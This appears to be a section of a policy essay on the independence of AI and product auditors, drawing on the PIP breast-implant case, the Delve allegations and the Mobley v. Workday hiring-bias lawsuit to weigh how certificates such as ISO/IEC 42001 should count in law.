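Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed after French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). It had to do more only if it had evidence that a device might not comply.

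DW went too far in taking this to mean that TÜV Rheinland was not responsible. The court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). It is strange that a certifier meant to protect patients was allowed to certify implants for ten years without examining one.

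Patients who relied on the same certificates could get different results depending on where they sued. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected every such claim they had decided, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017. In France, an appeal court overturned the Toulon judgment in 2015, and the highest civil court revived the case in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, after French patients had waited about a decade.

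An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who never runs a hiring vendor's model is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was at the PIP factory.

### The Delve allegations

A dispute in 2026 raised the possibility that some certificates had no real audit behind them. In March, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) published *Delve*, which accused the start-up Delve, whose software helps companies pass security audits, of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. The audits covered SOC 2, a US framework for reporting on how companies protect data, and ISO 27001, an information security standard. According to Cyber Matters' *the delve reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document with a different company name.

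Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their opinions, and that the supposedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates. Nobody has yet established who is right. Templates could explain why the reports look alike, but they would not explain conclusions written before the client had described its business, which is another of the allegations.

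If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies hold reports that don't reflect any real testing. IANS Research warns that the companies that relied on those reports may themselves face liability. An employer that buys hiring software because of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could be in a similar position, so it should at least confirm with the accreditation body that the certifier is accredited for that standard.

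### How independent are AI auditors?

In 2022 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed people who audit algorithms and recommended compulsory independent audits, publication of the main findings and formal evaluation of auditors. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues criticised policymakers for concentrating on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. The client often decides what the public sees, as HireVue did when it put its audit behind a nondisclosure agreement.

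The same problems now affect audits of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers usually give outsiders confidential access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 rather than as yes or no. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a separate firm that the company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has an enforceable right of access. They grade the evidence in the same way, and the lowest grade becomes the overall grade. An auditor with a 3 for independence therefore gets a low overall grade if it relies on records the vendor could have altered. This rule is useful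 because even an honest auditor can be working from false records.

They also consider auditors who use AI to check AI. If the auditor's tool comes from the same model family as the system under audit, both may miss the same faults. Adding more tools of the same kind helps little. If n reviewers make correlated mistakes, with correlation ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten AI reviewers are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real correlation will depend on the models and the task.

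### Do reputation and accreditation already solve the problem?

Certifiers can reply that a scandal would cost them far more than any single client is worth. Accreditation bodies check certifiers' competence, and ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from selling consultancy to the companies they certify. Some auditors do report candidly on clients who pay them. Before examining pymetrics, for instance, the Northeastern team secured the right to publish its findings.

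Reputation had some effect even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found signs that more accurate auditors could charge more. But a plant that wants a lenient report will look for an auditor known for leniency. Gujarat had certification, rotation and the threat of decertification, and auditors still reported most violations as legal. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it considered them so unreliable, which left auditors who lied with little to fear.

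TRUSTe kept its clients despite years of public criticism, partly because few visitors could tell which sites had misled them. TÜV Rheinland had a much bigger reputation and an official designation to lose, but it still missed the fraud. It may have been careless rather than eager to please PIP, but concern for reputation is supposed to prevent carelessness too. In the Delve case, an anonymous writer made the accusations, and it is unclear whether any oversight body had noticed a problem before then.

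Reputation works best when the people who rely on a certificate find out it was wrong and can punish the certifier. A bank that relies on a false security report may discover the truth when hackers steal its data. A rejected job applicant seldom learns that a hiring tool was biased, and isn't the certifier's customer. The employer may never notice either, since it doesn't see how the people it rejected would have performed. Certifiers of hiring tools therefore have less to fear from their mistakes than most auditors do.

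### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

Random assignment prevents a company from choosing a lenient auditor. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted it in national rules for environmental audits. The rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps on transparency and on who has authority over what.

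Random assignment of auditors would suit New York's audits of AI hiring tools well, because the calculation is standard and many firms could do it. It is harder for complex systems, which take an auditor months to understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Random assignment would also do little for voluntary certificates unless every scheme adopted it, because a vendor who disliked its assigned auditor could switch to another scheme or go without a certificate.

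If auditors are paid from a common pool, their income doesn't depend on pleasing the client. A regulator could charge every vendor a levy and pay auditors from the proceeds. The fee has to cover the cost of the work, or auditors will cut corners whoever pays them. India's rules leave fees to later guidelines, so they may omit this part of the Gujarat system. A cheaper half-measure is to let the company pay the auditor but forbid it to dismiss the auditor without good cause, as Upstart agreed with its monitor.

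Repeat audits make it risky for a certifier to lie. Suppose an honest report would cost a certifier $80,000 in future fees from a client. If only one false report in a hundred is discovered, the penalty has to exceed $8 million to make lying unprofitable. If a regulator repeats one audit in five and catches every false report among them, the penalty only has to exceed $400,000. Repeating a bias audit can also be cheap if the vendor has kept the data and the exact version of the model. The second auditor should collect some new data too, because rerunning the same calculation on unrepresentative applicants would only reproduce the first result.

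In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the whole reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mostly from lower pollution. Those figures depend on strong assumptions, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI audits.

Liability would make certifiers pay for careless work. Edelman proposed holding them liable for their worst errors if they fail to take reasonable care. TRUSTe sold its seal as a sign of trust, yet its own terms told visitors not to rely on it. But liability depends on someone discovering the harm and proving what caused it, which rejected applicants can rarely do. It could also deter good auditors from auditing risky systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, which is a sensible compromise if someone other than the auditors defines that practice.

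A public overseer could inspect the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, the body that oversees auditors of US listed companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. The PCAOB can investigate and fine auditors, but the companies still choose and pay them. A similar overseer for AI would make misconduct riskier, but auditors would still have a motive to please the companies that hire them.

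Public bodies can also miss problems. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition for years without comparing results between demographic groups. When it made that comparison in 2019, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. An overseer of bias auditors would need staff who can run the tests themselves, and a duty to publish what they find.

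These remedies work better together. An auditor who is paid more can still invent the results if nobody repeats the audits, and a lenient auditor will keep attracting clients between checks unless auditors are assigned at random. New York is a good place to combine the remedies, because its law already requires yearly audits with a fixed calculation. The city could assign each employer an auditor, collect the fees and repeat a fifth of the audits. It would also have to find the employers that now publish nothing.

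## What a certificate counts for in court: the Workday case

Workday, a US company whose software handles job applications for many large employers, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It is also the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, one of the first lawsuits to challenge the use of AI in hiring. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern who can be sued and who may join the case. On 9 March 2027, the judge will consider whether applicants can continue to sue as a group.

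### The claims and the tools

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its software disadvantages applicants by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

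His main claim is disparate impact, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity for a protected group, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

The dispute now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Spotlight and Fetch come from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

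Mobley's complaint also alleged that Workday's platform used pymetrics tests, and that people with mental health conditions would do worse on them. The Northeastern auditors had compared pymetrics results by sex and race, so their audit doesn't show whether the tests disadvantage people with disabilities. Workday told the court that the feature in question only connected employers to other companies' AI.

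### A vendor as its customers' agent

Workday argued that US employment discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in July 2024. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates.

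At the hearing she had asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know about the screening, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the vendor can't be the employers' agent, nobody seems to be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin also set a limit on software makers' liability. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet isn't liable, because its program took no part in choosing whom to hire. According to Mobley, Workday's tools were different because they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

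The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. Her ruling establishes that a vendor can be sued in this way. She made no finding about what Workday's software did, because at this stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Provisional approval requires little more than plausibility, and its main effect is that possible members are notified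 of the case. More than 15,000 people have joined.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked for class actions covering race, sex, age and disability, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, in which Workday argues that two companies built the three features with different data, that each customer configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the collective.

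Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weak because the plaintiffs aren't typical applicants. People who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejection wherever they applied. A better test would compare how older applicants fared at the same employers before and after a feature was switched on.

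Judge Lin has also had to decide which state claims can go ahead. Her order of 6 March 2026 led the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, mainly to defend their claims under California law (HR Dive (2026)). Bussing thought the order changed little (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June, Law360 reported, Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, and Lin called that position "odd" for a company based there. She then refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers (2026), *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

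The plaintiffs could also lose their age claim on appeal. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagreed with those rulings in 2024.

### What Workday's certificates cover

Both main rulings came before Workday announced its AI certificates. In June 2025, Workday published statements from two assessors (Workday, 2025). Schellman, a certification body, had certified the company's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, had assessed Workday's practices against NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

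Workday wrote in its announcement that the evaluations "validate our commitment to the highest standards of responsible AI", including fairness testing. But checking that a company follows its testing programme doesn't show whether older applicants do worse. Schellman's representative also described Schellman as Workday's "trusted partner in achieving ISO 42001 certification", which is unfortunate because a certification body's job is to judge its client.

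Workday's compliance page lists about a dozen products under the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, including human capital management, talent management and payroll. HiredScore isn't among them, although it is on the company's lists for the data security frameworks ISO 27001 and SOC 2. So two of the three disputed features appear to be outside the AI certificate's scope. The third, Candidate Skills Match, belongs to Workday Recruiting, which the list doesn't name either, though one of the broader listed products may include it.

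Even a listed product would not have its own certificate. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for Paycom, another HR software company, covers only the management system.

Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* comes closest to evidence about outcomes. At Workday's request, a firm called Secretariat compared results across demographic groups in Workday's own use of Spotlight. This comparison is more relevant to the lawsuit than either governance assessment, but it covers only one employer, and Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

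| Document | What the assessor examined | Evidence on outcomes for applicants |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Schellman) | Workday's AI management system | None directly |
| NIST framework attestation (Coalfire) | Workday's AI risk practices | None directly |
| Spotlight analysis (Secretariat) | Results by group in Workday's own use of the tool | One employer's results |

The certificate is also weak evidence of how Workday managed its tools in 2021, because it came years later. The collective covers claims going back to September 2020, more than three years before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, and Workday announced its certificate in June 2025.

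Other bias tests exist. HiredScore says that New York's audit law does not apply to Spotlight or Fetch but that it routinely audits its systems anyway. In January 2026 the plaintiffs complained that they were still waiting for Workday's bias audit documents, data and analysis. The delay was partly their own lawyers' fault. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), the lawyers had asked the court to compel production of bias testing but never filed the extra arguments the court requested, and they seemed to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months.

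### The employer's settings and the employer's data

The 2025 order excludes from the collective anyone whom the software screened only on criteria the employer chose. If a warehouse tells the system to reject everyone without a forklift licence, Workday is in the same position as the maker of a spreadsheet used to filter applicants. A person belongs to the collective only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and did not recommend the applicant, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

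Lin left open which labels count as a recommendation. The choice could matter a good deal. Suppose 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 aged 40 or over receive these labels:

| Label | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 280 | 200 |
| Good | 320 | 300 |
| Fair | 250 | 300 |
| Low | 150 | 200 |

If only "strong" counts as a recommendation, the impact ratio for older applicants is 0.20/0.28, or 0.71. If "good" counts too, the ratio is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, and if everything except "low" counts, it is 0.94. Employers also choose which labels are high enough when they decide whom to interview, and if an employer ignores the labels, they have no effect.

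An auditor hired by the vendor could calculate all three ratios but would need each employer's settings and decisions to tell which one describes what happened to applicants. Workday hosts its customers' applicant data, but its contracts forbid it from accessing confidential personal data without a court order. Workday can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, which match label an applicant received.

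A private auditor has no court order, so it needs consent from every customer. An auditor hired by one employer can see who got interviews but may not be able to examine the model or compare its results with other employers'. Vendors could solve much of this with contracts that let an independent auditor calculate totals by group without passing on anyone's records.

Age is harder to analyse, because employers may not record it. Lin suggested estimating it from graduation dates or work history. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has not analysed age, because the data obtained in the lawsuit doesn't include it. New York's required audits don't cover age either.

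Lin also rejected the argument that differences between employers must defeat a group claim. If one policy applies to everyone, plaintiffs can try to prove its net effect with nationwide statistics, even if some employers show no gap. An audit that finds no gap at one employer therefore wouldn't clear Workday. A small nationwide gap wouldn't clear every employer either, because pooled figures can hide serious gaps at individual employers, as they did for some pymetrics clients.

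### From no legal effect to a complete shield

An employer that publishes the yearly audit required by New York's law can still be sued for discrimination. Federal employment law gives no special status to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although a company can offer one as evidence.

Under California regulations in force since 1 October 2025, a court can consider evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, in a claim over an automated hiring system, but that evidence is not decisive. The quality, recency and scope of the tests matter, as do the results and the company's response. The hiring vendor that measured an impact ratio of 0.65 and had a manager accept the risk would gain little from its records, since they would show that it knew of the gap and did not correct it.

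Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 takes a similar approach. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) explains that since 1 October 2026, employers in the state can't defend a discrimination claim by saying an automated tool made the decision. The state's human rights commission may weigh evidence of anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. The bill's rules on notices to applicants take effect in October 2027.

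Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given companies more protection. In a suit by the state attorney general, the court would have presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it had met the Act's duties. The state could have rebutted that presumption with evidence of carelessness. A company could also have defended itself by showing that it had found and fixed a violation, for example through its own testing, and had otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The Act didn't require a certificate for this defense, but a certificate would have been convenient proof.

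Colorado postponed the Act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May. Companies therefore never got to use these protections, and the replacement might not keep them.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have protected AI developers in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage if they were certified by private bodies designated by the attorney general. It did not become law that year. Such a bill would do little for a company in Workday's position, because a state can't block claims under federal discrimination law.

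| Legal effect | Example | Position of an applicant who sues |
|---|---|---|
| None | New York's bias audits | The same as without an audit |
| Evidence | California and Connecticut | The company can point to its testing, and the applicant to its faults |
| Rebuttable presumption | Colorado's 2024 Act, since replaced | Not directly affected, since only the state could enforce the Act |
| Shield | Proposals for private certification bodies | The claim fails unless an exception applies |

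The EU's presumption of conformity resembles the third row.

### Federal agencies withdraw, but private claims remain

The US government has meanwhile moved away from disparate impact, the legal theory Mobley relies on. The EEOC supported him in 2024, citing guidance on AI in hiring that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025, the president issued Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact enforcement. In 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's hiring guidelines, and the EEOC now proposes to rescind those guidelines.

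None of this repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the age discrimination law in 2005. An applicant must normally file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court even if the agency does nothing. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, a law firm's advice to employers, notes that the order doesn't affect private lawsuits and might encourage state agencies to bring more cases. A defendant could still ask a court to adopt the Justice Department's reasoning, and if the Supreme Court adopted it, private claims would be at risk too.

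State law also remains available. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, as Mills reports. But in a December 2025 executive order, the White House criticised Colorado's Act and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The federal retreat matters most for investigation. The EEOC can demand records from employers, while private plaintiffs have to find lawyers with the time and money to get them. Lin called Mobley's case important but had to ask whether his lawyers intended to invest the resources it required. Without an active federal enforcer, fewer biased tools will be discovered, and a vendor has less reason to fear that anyone will compare its certificate with its tool's results.

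### Whether certification should earn legal protection

The best argument for protection is that testing can hurt the company that does it. Plaintiffs may obtain a bias audit that finds a gap, as Mobley's lawyers hope to obtain Workday's. In her 2024 order, Lin dismissed the California-law claim that Workday had aided employers' discrimination, partly because Mobley hadn't alleged that Workday knew of it. An audit showing that a particular client's results were discriminatory could help establish that knowledge. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a vendor not to test, or to keep the results confidential as legal advice.

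Protection would also give small vendors some certainty. A company with ten employees can't afford years of litigation to learn whether its testing was good enough. If a certificate reduced that risk, more vendors would pay for one, and certifiers could set stricter requirements.

But a shield would let a private certifier decide a question that courts now decide. The vendor usually chooses and pays that certifier, an arrangement that can lead to false results, as it did in Gujarat. The companies most eager for a shield may also be those with the most to fear from a lawsuit, much as untrustworthy websites were more likely to buy a TRUSTe seal. And if the certifier owed no legal duty to applicants, as German courts held about patients in the breast implant case, a rejected applicant might have nobody to sue.

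Legal protection based on ISO/IEC 42001 certification would be especially hard to justify, because the standard sets no limit on the gap in outcomes between groups and doesn't require anyone to measure it. Such protection could also stop the public from learning whether the certificate was deserved. Workday's contracts let it access applicants' data under a court order, so a lawsuit can produce evidence that its certifier may never see. If a certificate ended the case at the start, nobody would obtain that order.

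California's approach is the best of those now in force. It gives careful companies a reason to test and lets a court discount a test that was old, narrow or ignored. It doesn't fully remove companies' fear that testing will produce evidence against them, so legislators could add limited protection for those that test. For example, a vendor that finds a gap, reports it to its customers and fixes it within a few months could be spared fines and extra damages for that period, while applicants kept their right to compensation. To qualify, the vendor would have to show test results for the version and groups in dispute, which Workday's AI management certificate could not supply.
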